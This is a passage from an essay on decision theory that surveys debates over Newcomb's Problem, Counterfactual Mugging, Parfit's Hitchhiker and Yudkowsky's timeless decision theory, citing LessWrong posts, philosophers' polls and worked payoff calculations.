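He also asked readers to imagine higher stakes. An asteroid is heading for Earth, the open box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the closed box may hold one that always works. With a Predictor that is 99% accurate, Earth survives 99% of the time if the chooser takes one box and 10.9% of the time if she takes both. The dominance argument for two-boxing still applies, even though these figures make two-boxing look much worse. If the good deflector is there, Earth survives either way, and if it isn't, the poor one is the only hope, so a convinced two-boxer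 would have no new reason to change her mind.

### Rachel and Irene

Yudkowsky quoted at length an earlier reply by the philosopher James Joyce, from *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In Joyce's version, a psychologist puts $1,000,000 in your account if they predict that you will refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refused the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel took it and is not. When Irene asks why she took it, Rachel says that she knew she was the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it too, so $1,000 was the most she was going to get. She admits that she wishes she were the refusing type, but says that she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice.

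Rachel's answer challenges the claim that the Predictor rewards choices. The psychologist paid Irene before she chose, so Rachel can say that the payment was for being a certain type of person. Both descriptions are accurate, since the payment depended only on what Irene was going to choose, but her actual refusal did not cause it. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the game does not punish a way of thinking as such, but it doesn't follow that refusing the $1,000 made Irene rich.

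Rachel envies Irene's account rather than her choice, as changing one at a time shows. If Rachel had made Irene's choice with her own account unchanged, she would have ended up with nothing, but if she had kept her own choice and had Irene's account, she would have had $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to this. Hardly anyone gets $1,001,000 from a reliable predictor. To be in Irene's position, Rachel had to be someone who would refuse the $1,000, and she was free to refuse it. She treats her type as fixed, like her height, although it consists of how she is going to decide. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that people who don't jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who do. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because jumping causes the fall, so Rachel's own rule would tell her not to jump.

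She therefore envies Irene's "mere choice" if a choice includes everything a good predictor would have inferred from it, but not if it includes only what the choice brings about. A causal decision theorist will insist on the narrower reading, so the envy principle can't persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to take one box.

This leaves the conclusion that a rule should be replaced if it reliably makes you poorer. Yudkowsky proposed finding the agents who leave with the most money, working out what they have in common, and using that to decide what is reasonable. He said he would give up even Bayesian probability theory if its decisions systematically earned less than an alternative's. Two-boxers reject this test. Schwarz, for instance, writes that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million, and he doesn't think this counts against calling them irrational.

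### Chappell's threat-ignorer

The philosopher Richard Chappell challenged this test on LessWrong in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010). He noted that the philosopher David Gauthier had defended a position like Yudkowsky's, and presented Derek Parfit's counterarguments. In one of the simpler ones, a demon scans your brain and tortures you if you are too rational. You would be better off being less rational, but it doesn't follow that the acts of less rational people are reasonable.

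His main example is a variation on one of Parfit's stories. Tom visibly carries out his threats whatever the cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him visibly ignore all threats, so Tom leaves him alone. One day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both.

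Chappell concludes that Joe was wise to acquire the disposition and foolish to act on it, which is also what causal decision theorists say about a disposition to take one box. An earlier blog post, *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), calls a disposition *desirable* if having it is best all things considered, and *rationality-enhancing* if the acts it produces have high expected value. A disposition can be one without being the other because other people may reward or punish you for the disposition itself.

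One reply on LessWrong was that the demon is irrelevant because it punishes agents for how they think, regardless of what they do. The theories being developed on the site were meant for problems where only what an agent would do matters. This reply answers the demon case but doesn't apply to Joe's, because Tom normally decides whether to threaten Joe by looking at what Joe would do.

A numerical example shows why Joe's case is harder. Suppose Joe loses 1 unit of utility each day he shines shoes and 1,000,000 if he dies, and that on one day in ten million, Tom threatens someone who ignores threats. If Joe ignores threats, he loses an average of 0.1 a day, compared with 1 a day if he gives in. But on the day of the glitch, he loses 1,000,000 by ignoring the threat and only 1 by giving in. People who ignore threats therefore do better on average, but among people who face a threat, those who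 give in do better. "Rational agents should win" doesn't determine which comparison to make, and Chappell's critics and supporters may be assessing different things.

However, Joe's case is not exactly parallel to Newcomb's Problem. Tom's last threat came from a glitch and had nothing to do with Joe's disposition, whereas the contents of the closed box are closely tied to the chooser's disposition. If Tom never had such a glitch, Joe would never have to act on his disposition.

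Another reader thought that game theory already handled these cases. In this reader's view, Joe wants to make Tom *believe* that he will follow a certain strategy, not to be irrational. Once Tom believes it, following the strategy may be Joe's best response. The reader also considered a perfect predictor impossible and compared Newcomb's Problem to dividing by zero. Others answered that such problems work like unit tests in programming, because a wrong answer on a contrived case may reveal an error that also affects realistic ones. The reader did not accept this, but came to think that publishing unchangeable source code is much the same as precommitting for free.

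### Agents that can rewrite themselves

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky used the same idea to argue from CDT's own standards. He worked on AI that can modify itself, and he observed that a program with access to its own source code can easily precommit. If it follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's Problem, it will rewrite itself to take one box, for the same reason that any precommitment made before the forecast is rational under CDT. The new element is that following CDT leads the agent to give it up permanently.

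A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code would not make itself take one box in every case. Suppose it rewrites itself at 7:00. One Predictor scanned its code at 6:00 and has already filled the boxes, and another will scan it at 8:00. According to CDT, code that takes one box from the 8:00 Predictor causes the million to be there. Nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can change what the 6:00 Predictor did, so code that takes both of that Predictor's boxes is worth $1,000 more. The best program by CDT's standards therefore takes one box from the later Predictor and both from the earlier one.

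LessWrong writers nicknamed this successor "Son-of-CDT". *Son of CDT*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, describes it as the code a CDT agent would write for a new agent that it expected to face Newcomb's Problem. The successor's choice depends on whether the rewrite can causally influence the forecast, not on when the forecast is made. If a Predictor makes its forecast at 8:00 from a copy of the code saved at 6:00, the rewrite can't affect that forecast either, so the successor again takes both boxes. If either Predictor could foresee the rewrite from the old code, it will have left the closed box empty, and Son-of-CDT will get $1,000.

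CDT therefore lacks reflective consistency, meaning that an agent following it would rewrite its own decision rule if it could. Many causal decision theorists accept this. One reader commenting on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that Joyce agrees that causal decision theorists would want to turn themselves into one-boxers. They can defend CDT with Chappell's distinction, since a correct theory of rational action may recommend that an agent stop following it.

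That defence protects CDT as an account of which acts are rational, but gives a designer little reason to keep it in a machine that will face predictors. The argument also doesn't establish all that Yudkowsky wanted. He advised taking one box even if you first hear of the problem after the Predictor has gone, whereas Son-of-CDT, the theory CDT agents would adopt, recommends taking both. A theory that recommends one box in that situation therefore needs a different justification.

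### What philosophers and LessWrong readers choose

Yudkowsky called two-boxing the dominant consensus in decision theory. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, put the question to philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. The 2009 results appear in a LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013), beside those of LessWrong's own 2012 survey:

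| Group | Sample | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who picked a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 70% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 47% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | about 1,070 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 56% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 10% |

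Two-boxing is the more popular answer among philosophers, but not a consensus. Nearly half of the faculty surveyed in 2009 chose neither answer, most often because they didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists favored two-boxing by a wider margin, but the sample included only 31 of them, and the majority would have reversed if six had switched sides.

The drop in two-boxing between 2009 and 2020 may not mean that philosophers changed their minds. The 2009 survey covered 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, while the 2020 survey targeted a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. The 2020 percentages also exclude everyone who skipped the question or did not know the problem. Excluding the same people from the 2009 figures gives about 30% for one box and 44% for two.

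Faculty and specialists favour two-boxing more than undergraduates do, which suggests that people move towards it as they learn the arguments. But the survey didn't follow the same people over time, and those who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to become decision theorists. Even if training does change minds, it could be teaching people the better argument or just the prevailing one.

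The same doubt applies more strongly to LessWrong. Nine in ten readers who picked a side favored one-boxing, but by 2012 they had spent years reading posts that nearly all argued for it or assumed it. The 2013 post raises this possibility, and its author, a one-boxer, thought the opposing majority among experts was a reason to re-examine the question.

The post also tested whether readers were hedging. With a perfect Predictor, one-boxing gains $999,000 if the one-boxers' theory is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong, so someone who weighs these stakes by her confidence in each theory would take one box if she gave the one-boxers' theory more than a 0.1% chance of being right. Most readers who answered a follow-up poll were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, so hedging probably doesn't explain much of the result.

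Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that professional philosophers mostly favoured two boxes and other groups tended to favour one, with the largest samples closest to an even split. One reader doubted that the answers could be combined, because many people seem to hear the question as asking whether they could fool the Predictor. Academic decision theorists know that the problem rules this out, so their two-boxing needs another explanation. For everyone else, a poll that records only the number of boxes doesn't show whether a two-boxer accepts the dominance argument or doubts that the Predictor is accurate.

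## Counterfactual Mugging, argued before there was a theory for it

The slogan that rational agents should win is easiest to apply when the winners can be identified by their money, as in Newcomb's Problem. On 19 March 2009 the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov posted Counterfactual Mugging, a problem in which an agent who reasons like a one-boxer visibly ends up poorer.

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the Predictor tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the Predictor asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. The Predictor is completely honest and can work out what you would do even in situations that never arise. Your answer has no other effects. Nesov asked whether paying is "an example of winning" when the only benefit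 lies in a course of events that didn't happen.

Nesov told one reader that he had designed Counterfactual Mugging so that the decision he thought correct would look like a loss. That reader had talked himself into taking one box in Newcomb's Problem by pretending that his choice changes what is in the boxes. The same pretence doesn't help in Counterfactual Mugging, because you already know how the coin landed.

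### The sum before and after the toss

Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and the expected payoffs are:

```
would pay:     0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100  =  4,950
would refuse:  0.5 × 0      − 0.5 × 0    =      0
```

Once the coin has landed tails, they are:

```
pay:     −100
refuse:     0
```

CDT considers only the payoffs that remain after the toss, because paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads. EDT does the same. In Newcomb's problem, it recommended taking one box because that choice was evidence that the million was there, but here the agent already knows that she won't get the $10,000, whatever she does. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* therefore says that both theories recommend not paying. One-boxers who had relied on the Predictor's track record needed a new reason to pay.

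Agents who would pay do better on average, but among agents who see tails, those who refuse do better. Chappell's story of Joe and the bomb had the same pattern, but only because of a glitch in Tom's behaviour, whereas Nesov's Predictor works exactly as described.

The Predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. If it is right with probability *a* about both kinds of agent, the expected value before the toss is 5,000*a* − 50 for someone who would pay and 5,000(1 − *a*) for someone who would refuse. Paying is better whenever *a* is above 0.505. One reader of topynate's *Precommitting to paying Omega* (2009), a thread that opened the next day, said that even 50.1% accuracy would be enough with suitable payoffs, as long as nobody could fool the Predictor's method. At that accuracy, the prize in Nesov's problem would have to be more than $50,000.

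### What Nesov ruled out

Nesov ruled out three easy reasons for paying, one of which is precommitment. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if you refused. Refusing would then cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even CDT would pay. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* page, people generally agree that you should precommit if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you didn't. Nesov therefore has you learn about the game after the coin has landed.

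He also stipulated that you will never meet the Predictor again. Otherwise the $100 could be an investment in later rounds.

Nesov's remaining stipulation is that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of reality, so practically nobody gets the prize. It addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which many LessWrong readers accepted and which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. If the coin depended on a quantum event, half of your successors really would receive $10,000, and one commenter urged readers to "take one for the team".

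Another reader complained that such a coin isn't fair. Someone replied with the example of the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi. The digit is the same in every branch, but someone who hasn't calculated it should still give odd and even a probability of one half each. The Predictor could even know the result beforehand, as long as that knowledge didn't influence its decision to play. A Predictor that wanted money and could foresee the toss would play only when the coin would land tails.

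### Paying because you would have wanted to bind yourself

A LessWrong user called MBlume defended paying by imagining that the coin lands heads and the Predictor says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, you should want to be that sort of person, and wanting this commits you to paying if asked. MBlume wrote that "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X", where Y is the request and X is paying.

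One reader showed that the regret in this story also arises when the bet is a bad one. Suppose the Predictor asks for $10,000 on tails and offers $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, someone who would have refused to pay still wishes he were a payer, because he would have received $100 for nothing. But before the toss the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950, and he would be right to reject it. MBlume's conclusion therefore depends on the bet having a positive expected value before the toss, and the regret adds no further support.

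MBlume then proposed a general rule: take any action to which your past self would have precommitted, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. But a past self with perfect knowledge would have known that the coin would land tails, and would not have agreed to pay. MBlume noticed this and revised the rule so that you pay if some true fact, such as the existence of the game, would have led your past self to precommit. But your past self could also have learned that the coin would land tails, and the rule doesn't explain why that fact should be left out.

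MBlume's last formulation was that "what would you do in this situation?" and "what would you like to precommit to doing in it?" should be the same question for a rational agent. A commenter who worked on self-modifying AI agreed. He argued that any agent that refused to pay in such situations would rewrite itself to do so, so he spent little time on decision theories that would lead an agent to replace them.

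This is the argument from reflective consistency again, and it has the same gap as before. A CDT agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed gains nothing by rewriting itself to pay for *that* toss. The argument covers Nesov's case only if the agent adopted a general rule before it knew which games it would face.

Some readers favored paying because you might be the Predictor's simulation, the same reason Aaronson had given for taking one box. The Predictor would tell the simulation that the coin landed tails, and if you are that simulation, paying earns the real you $10,000. If *s* is the probability that you are the simulation, paying has an expected value of 10,000*s* − 100(1 − *s*) dollars, which is positive when *s* is above 1/101. One reply, much like Wolfgang's to Aaronson, was that the Predictor might not need a simulation, because checking which decision theory you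 follow could be enough.

### Refusing because the coin has landed

The arguments for refusing were simpler. One reader would have agreed to the bet when the chances were 0.5 and 0.5, but saw no reason to agree once they were 1 and 0. Another said the game rewards a precommitment, whereas the Predictor asks for a commitment after the fact. On this view, you know something your earlier self didn't, and rational people are supposed to act on new information. A third compared paying to buying a lottery ticket after the draw. The ticket might have been a bargain beforehand, but now you know it lost.

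The reader with the lottery ticket also thought that deciding in advance to pay wouldn't be enough. Your only motive for paying is the hope of $10,000, and that hope is gone by the time you have to pay. Unless something still binds you then, such as a contract, you can't count on yourself to pay. So he saw no inconsistency in advising people to bind themselves beforehand and advising those who hadn't to refuse.

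His opponent answered that a Predictor foresees decisions you haven't made yet, so it makes no difference whether you decide before or after the toss. If you wait for the toss and would then refuse on tails, you get nothing on heads, just as if you had announced your refusal in advance. The reader accepted all of this but asked why he should still care how the Predictor would have acted on heads, once the coin had landed tails.

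By this point the two agreed about the facts and the arithmetic, but they disagreed about which state of knowledge you should evaluate the choice from, a question another reader had raised near the top of the thread. He thought the natural answer was the state you are actually in, and that this was also the one that wins, "at least in this world".

### Whether the offer might come again

For some readers, the answer depended on whether the game would be repeated. One said he would pay if there were going to be more tosses. He refused when he learned that the Predictor would leave the galaxy for good, though he would gladly have taken the bet before the toss. Another reader asked him why he didn't commit to paying right away, since anyone reading the post hadn't yet seen the coin. If the chance of ever meeting the Predictor is *p*, the commitment is worth *p* × $4,950, which is tiny but positive.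 This reader placed the decision at the moment you first consider the problem, rather than when the Predictor asks for the money.

A third reader accepted the commitment but limited it. If he had never thought about the problem before the Predictor approached him, paying would lose him $100 now and could benefit him only in later encounters. Paying would then be worth *p* × $4,950 − $100, where *p* is the chance of another encounter, so he would pay only if *p* was above about 2%.

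Repetition may not give you a reason to pay, though. One commenter pointed out that the Predictor doesn't look back at earlier rounds. How it treats you in the next round depends on what you would do in that round, so you could refuse today and still become a payer tomorrow. The reply was that the reasoning that leads you to refuse today will probably lead you to refuse tomorrow too. Refusing is then evidence that you will win less in future, which matters under EDT. Under CDT, paying today helps only if it changes how you behave later, for instance by forming a habit.

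According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people say yes if the Predictor is a regular feature of the environment that often asks such questions. This only weakly supports paying in Nesov's case. Regular offers make the Predictor easier to believe, which matters because a habit of paying strangers who tell this story would lose you money if most of them were con men. But regular offers also involve repetition, which Nesov excluded, so people may be saying yes to a different problem.

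More realistic versions have the same trouble. One reader imagined that a lottery company visits your house while you are out, with its last two tickets, one of which is worth $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys you a ticket for $100, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back, and the reader thought this case was exactly analogous to Counterfactual Mugging. Others disagreed, because you have to go on living next to Bob and would like him to do such favours again. It also isn't clear that Bob would have kept the $10,000 from someone who wasn't going to repay him.

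One reader of *Precommitting to paying Omega* asked why anyone was thinking about such an improbable question. Another offered nuclear deterrence as a close real-world case. A country threatens to retaliate because the threat may prevent an attack, but once an attack has come, retaliating can no longer prevent it.

### An answer without a procedure

On 20 July 2009, MBlume, who sided with those who would pay, asked in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* where the 0.5 in the sum comes from. MBlume replaces the coin with an urn that holds one marble, either red or blue. The Predictor looks inside. If the marble is blue, it asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If the marble is red, it gives you 1,000, provided that you would have paid on blue. You have studied the urn for years, and your estimate of the odds has gone up and down. A prediction market you didn't know about has also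 been following the question, and the Predictor now shows you its price chart.

Because the stakes are equal, the answer depends only on the probability you use. If you use an old estimate of 60% for red, agreeing to pay is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. If you use 40%, it is worth −200. If you use everything you know, including the Predictor's report that the marble is blue, it is worth −1,000. Someone who wants to pay in Nesov's problem has to ignore the result of the toss, but presumably not everything else she has learned, and nobody had said how much she should ignore.

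One reader suggested the ordinary rule of doing your best with all the information you have, which leads to refusing to pay. A reply distinguished the probability of a result given that the coin was tossed from its probability given that the Predictor is now asking for money. The case for paying depends on the first probability. But the reply called this an "utterly alien question" about probability, and it did not settle which facts about the urn belong to the toss and which to the request.

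Another comment said that the payers had picked, of the two possible answers, the one that an agent would not want to rewrite, and had not derived it from a general decision theory. A causal decision theorist can point to a standard formalism, the Markov decision process, in which the agent's act and the current state of the world determine the probabilities of what happens next, and the agent maximizes its total expected reward. But in problems like Nesov's, the reward on heads depends on what the agent *would* have done on tails, and the formalism doesn't define a quantity that a reflectively consistent agent would maximize.

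At least one person had proposed a decision procedure earlier. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions now to maximize your current expected utility, and then stick to the plan. Easwaran reported that someone following this rule would take one box in Newcomb's Problem and smoke in the Smoking Lesion. Von Korff also imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day, which readers recognized as a repeated version of Nesov's problem. Under his rule, you pay if you made your plan before the toss, but refuse if you make it when the Predictor asks for the money. The rule is therefore incomplete without a reason to plan from the earlier moment.

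### Parfit's Hitchhiker and who gets the benefit

Less than a day before MBlume's post, Yudkowsky had published *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009). It opens with Parfit's Hitchhiker, which also asks an agent to pay after the fact. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. He is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces, and you are both entirely selfish. He will take you to town if you will give him $100 from a cash machine once you get there. You would like to say yes and mean it, but you know that in town you will have no reason to pay. You say yes anyway, he sees that you are lying, and he drives off.

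Someone who follows CDT dies in the desert, unless she can bind herself first. In town, CDT would compare losing $100 with losing nothing, just as it does after the coin lands tails. Refusing has very different consequences in the two stories, however:

| | Agent who would pay | Agent who would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hitchhiker | Alive and $100 poorer | Dead |
| Coin lands tails | $100 poorer | No change |
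| Coin lands heads | $10,000 richer | No change |

If the driver is never wrong, everyone who reaches the cash machine pays, so no refuser is there with an extra $100. In Nesov's problem, there can be many refusers who saw tails, and each is better off than the people who saw tails and paid. LessWrong calls cases like the hitchhiker's "all-upside" because the agent who pays is better off in the situation she is actually in. Newcomb's Problem is also all-upside. Counterfactual Mugging is "mixed-upside" because the benefit goes to a possible self who got heads. Someone could therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse the Predictor if she thinks a way of deciding is good only when it benefits the person who actually has to decide.

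One reader treated his counterfactual self as another person and would have made a small sacrifice to spare him a large loss. A defender of paying rejected this explanation because no such person exists, and he thought it a mistake to trade with a fiction. On his account, the agent pays because of her own preferences, which cover both ways the coin could have landed. It follows, according to a further comment, that an agent built from the start to care only about what happens on tails would have no reason to pay. The disagreement is then about whether learning the result should also change what the agent cares about. If it should, only the loss on tails is left to consider.

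Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it independently devised a later variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. The Predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who never pays gets nothing. Leong offered this as a reason to care about Nesov's problem. It shows that ignoring the other outcome can leave you poorer whichever way the coin lands. But each payment still benefits only the self who got the other result. On tails, an agent who would have paid on heads gets $10,000 if she refuses and $9,900 if she pays, so someone determined to refuse can make the same argument as before.

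### The problems on Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky wrote that his still unpublished theory, provisionally called timeless decision theory, handled Parfit's Hitchhiker, Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma without treating precommitment as a separate step. Readers objected that they could hardly extend a theory they hadn't seen. Yudkowsky listed three problems that the theory did not solve.

One came from Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the other four agents an eighth each, keeping a quarter each for themselves. All six gain. The four agents with an eighth are then easy to tempt away, and the process never ends, because for every majority there is another whose members would all get more. A commenter pointed out that cooperative game theory already had a name for this, an "empty core", but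 no really good solution.

Yudkowsky's theory also had a problem with regress. It worked when the other agents' behaviour depended only on what you would do, as with the driver in the desert, or when the other agent reasoned symmetrically. But two agents might each exploit anyone who cooperated unconditionally, and cooperate only if the other cooperates *because* it expects cooperation. Each agent's choice then depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, and Yudkowsky had no general way to end the regress.

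The third problem was Nesov's coin toss with larger sums and heads and tails swapped. The Predictor asks for $1,000 on heads and would have given $1,000,000 on tails, so agreeing to pay has an expected value of $499,500 before the toss. Yudkowsky first credited the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then corrected himself. Drescher's version used Newcomb's boxes with the large one transparent. The large box contains the million only if the Predictor expects you to take one box whether you see it full or empty, and the Predictor errs 1% of the time.

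Yudkowsky had no doubt that the answer was to pay, since an agent that expected many such problems would rewrite itself to do so. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'". He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know. He could describe this informally but could not write down an algorithm that uses the choice it would make in one state of knowledge to settle its choice in another. Wei Dai proposed one on LessWrong the following month.

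## Timeless decision theory

Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory (TDT) any time soon. After learning that TDT was mainly about uncertainty over the results of computations, Dai asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said so earlier and saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August 2009 with a short sketch, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and gave a much longer account in *Timeless Decision Theory* the following year. The sketch summarizes the theory in one sentence, which begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and extends this to every other place where the same computation runs, such as a Predictor's simulation.

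### Two calculators

Yudkowsky starts from an example that involves no choice. Two calculators are set to multiply 123 by 456. You examine both on Earth in complete physical detail, but you don't do the multiplication yourself. One calculator then goes to Mars and the other to Venus. If you hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

Two sealed envelopes with copies of the same letter would also be correlated, because the copies have a common cause in the original. But if you had read the original first, it would screen off each copy from the other, and opening one envelope would tell you nothing new about the other. The calculators don't fit this pattern. You have already observed everything in their shared physical past, so the rules of causal graphs require your remaining uncertainty about the two displays to be independent, and it isn't.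 Yudkowsky concludes that the graph is missing a node, which stands for the result of the computation:

```
result of 123 × 456  --->  display on Mars
result of 123 × 456  --->  display on Venus
```

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a fully specified computation will yield. The new node behaves much like an ordinary cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence about the true product and suspect that the third calculator had made an error.

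The same reasoning applies to an agent and a Predictor. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and knows that the Predictor has run a copy of it. It doesn't yet know what it will choose, and its uncertainty about its choice is correlated with its uncertainty about the Predictor's forecast. Neither the choice nor the forecast causes the other, and the agent has already observed the code that produces both. The graph must therefore include a common cause that the agent hasn't observed, which is the output of its decision computation.

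Yudkowsky gave this argument in a follow-up post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), to answer the charge that he had assumed the favored answer to Newcomb's Problem by making all copies of the agent change together. The argument answers only part of the charge. The calculator example shows that an accurate graph needs a node for the output, but a causal decision theorist can add that node and still evaluate her choice by intervening on her physical act. Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that someone can use his diagrams without adopting his decision rule. His case for intervening on the output rests on the results the rule produces.

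### The formula

An agent that follows TDT evaluates its options in three steps:

1. It adds a node to the causal graph for the output of its own decision computation, with arrows to everything that depends on that output.
2. It conditions on the known starting state of the computation, including its own desires and beliefs. This screens off whatever made the agent the way it is.
3. For each available act A, it intervenes on the output node, sets it to A, and works out what would follow. It then chooses the A with the highest expected utility.

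TDT's expected utility differs from that of EDT and CDT only in the probability given to each outcome O:

```
EDT:  P(O | act = A)
CDT:  P(O | do(act = A))
TDT:  P(O | do(output of this computation = A), rest of the universe)
```

Yudkowsky uses an arrow to write the counterfactual "if this computation yielded A, then O would happen", and calculates it by intervention. "This computation" is the same calculation that evaluates the formula. A program that had to run itself to find its own output would never finish, but the intervention avoids this regress because the program assumes each possible output in turn instead of computing it.

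The intervention also blocks a bad inference that Gary Drescher described. Suppose an agent can take any of seven options, numbered by their worth from 1 to 7, and knows that it always takes the best one. After valuing option 7 at 7, it considers option 6. It reasons that if it took option 6, that option would have to be the best and so worth at least 7, which contradicts its actual worth of 6. Under TDT, the agent infers nothing about the reasons for an output when it supposes that output, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

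### Newcomb's Problem and the Smoking Lesion

In Newcomb's Problem, both the act and the forecast depend on the output:

```
output of the computation  --->  act       --->  payoff
output of the computation  --->  forecast  --->  payoff
```

TDT's graph of the problem looks like Schwarz's, with the output of the agent's decision computation in place of the agent's disposition. CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves the forecast unchanged. TDT intervenes on the output, so the forecast changes along with the act. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. EDT gives the same values, but TDT doesn't treat the choice as evidence about the agent's character.

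Yudkowsky also argues that CDT misestimates how much the agent will win. Suppose that half of all closed boxes contain the million, and a causal decision theorist assumes a 50% chance that hers does. She expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, although people who take both average $101,000. She could reply that she is comparing two acts, and that taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance that the closed box is full. She could also lower that chance to 10% once she realizes that she is going to take both, which would correct her forecast but not change her choice.

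In the Smoking Lesion, the lesion comes before the agent's computation, not after it:

```
lesion  --->  liking for smoking  --->  act
lesion  --->  cancer
output of the computation  --->  act
```

In the second step, the agent notes that she likes smoking, which raises her estimate of her chance of cancer. In the third step, she sets the output first to "smoke" and then to "abstain". Neither setting changes that estimate, so smoking has the higher expected utility by the value of the pleasure. The tickle defence reached the same result for EDT, and Yudkowsky refers to Eells's "tickle" by name, but EDT needs the agent to know her own desires almost perfectly. Yudkowsky says that an agent who can't observe her own desires falls outside TDT as he formulated it, but the intervention would still lead her to smoke, because it never changes her estimate of anything that comes before the output.

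TDT therefore recommends both taking one box and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had called inconsistent. Their table paired the Predictor's forecast with the cancer. According to TDT, the forecast depends on what the agent's computation yields, whereas the lesion only helps determine which computation she runs. Yudkowsky thinks of free will in the same way, with a person's upbringing helping to determine who is making the decision, but what she decides being up to her.

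*Timeless Decision Theory* adds a case called Newcomb's Soda, which has the structure of the Smoking Lesion and the payoffs of Newcomb's Problem. In a blind trial, you drink one of two sodas, which give you an unconscious desire for either chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who got the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. EDT recommends chocolate because it values that choice at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. CDT and TDT both recommend vanilla because your choice of ice cream has no effect on which soda you drank.

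Yudkowsky uses the soda problem to argue against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal expected utility together. In Newcomb's Problem, one-boxing has $799,000 more evidential expected utility than two-boxing and $1,000 less causal expected utility, so it is preferred if the evidential weight is above 1/800. The same weight favors chocolate in the soda case. A weighted mixture therefore can't explain why someone would take one box and eat vanilla, yet three of the four friends Yudkowsky asked did so. The fourth took both boxes and ate vanilla. Yudkowsky admits that this is a very small sample, but it shows that some people who take one box are not following EDT.

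### Problems that depend only on the choice

Yudkowsky claims only that TDT does best in problems he calls *decision-determined*. As in 2008, he sets aside problems that reward a particular way of thinking, such as choosing by alphabetical order.

In a decision-determined problem, the rules that produce the outcome may involve chance, but the only property of the agent they may refer to is what she chooses in some decision that she definitely faces. They may refer to this choice before she makes it, as the Predictor does, but not to her genes, name or method of reasoning. Yudkowsky argues that CDT suits a narrower class, *action-determined* problems, where the outcome depends only on acts that the agent has already performed.

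The outcome must depend only on the choice, and this can be false even if people who made the same choice have always had the same outcome. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. If everyone who took B had a rare gene, and B would make other people ill for only a day, then the outcome depends on the gene as well as the choice. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's Problem also doesn't meet this requirement, because his Predictor leaves the box empty if it expects you to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky therefore assumes a Predictor that ignores how you decide.

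Yudkowsky then imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the outcome for agents who make each choice and picks the choice with the best outcome. Almost by definition, no agent can do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, and she is reflectively consistent because she never has a reason to rewrite her decision rule or bind herself in advance. The substantive claims are that decision-determined problems are a fair test of rationality and that TDT makes the same choices as Gloria on them.

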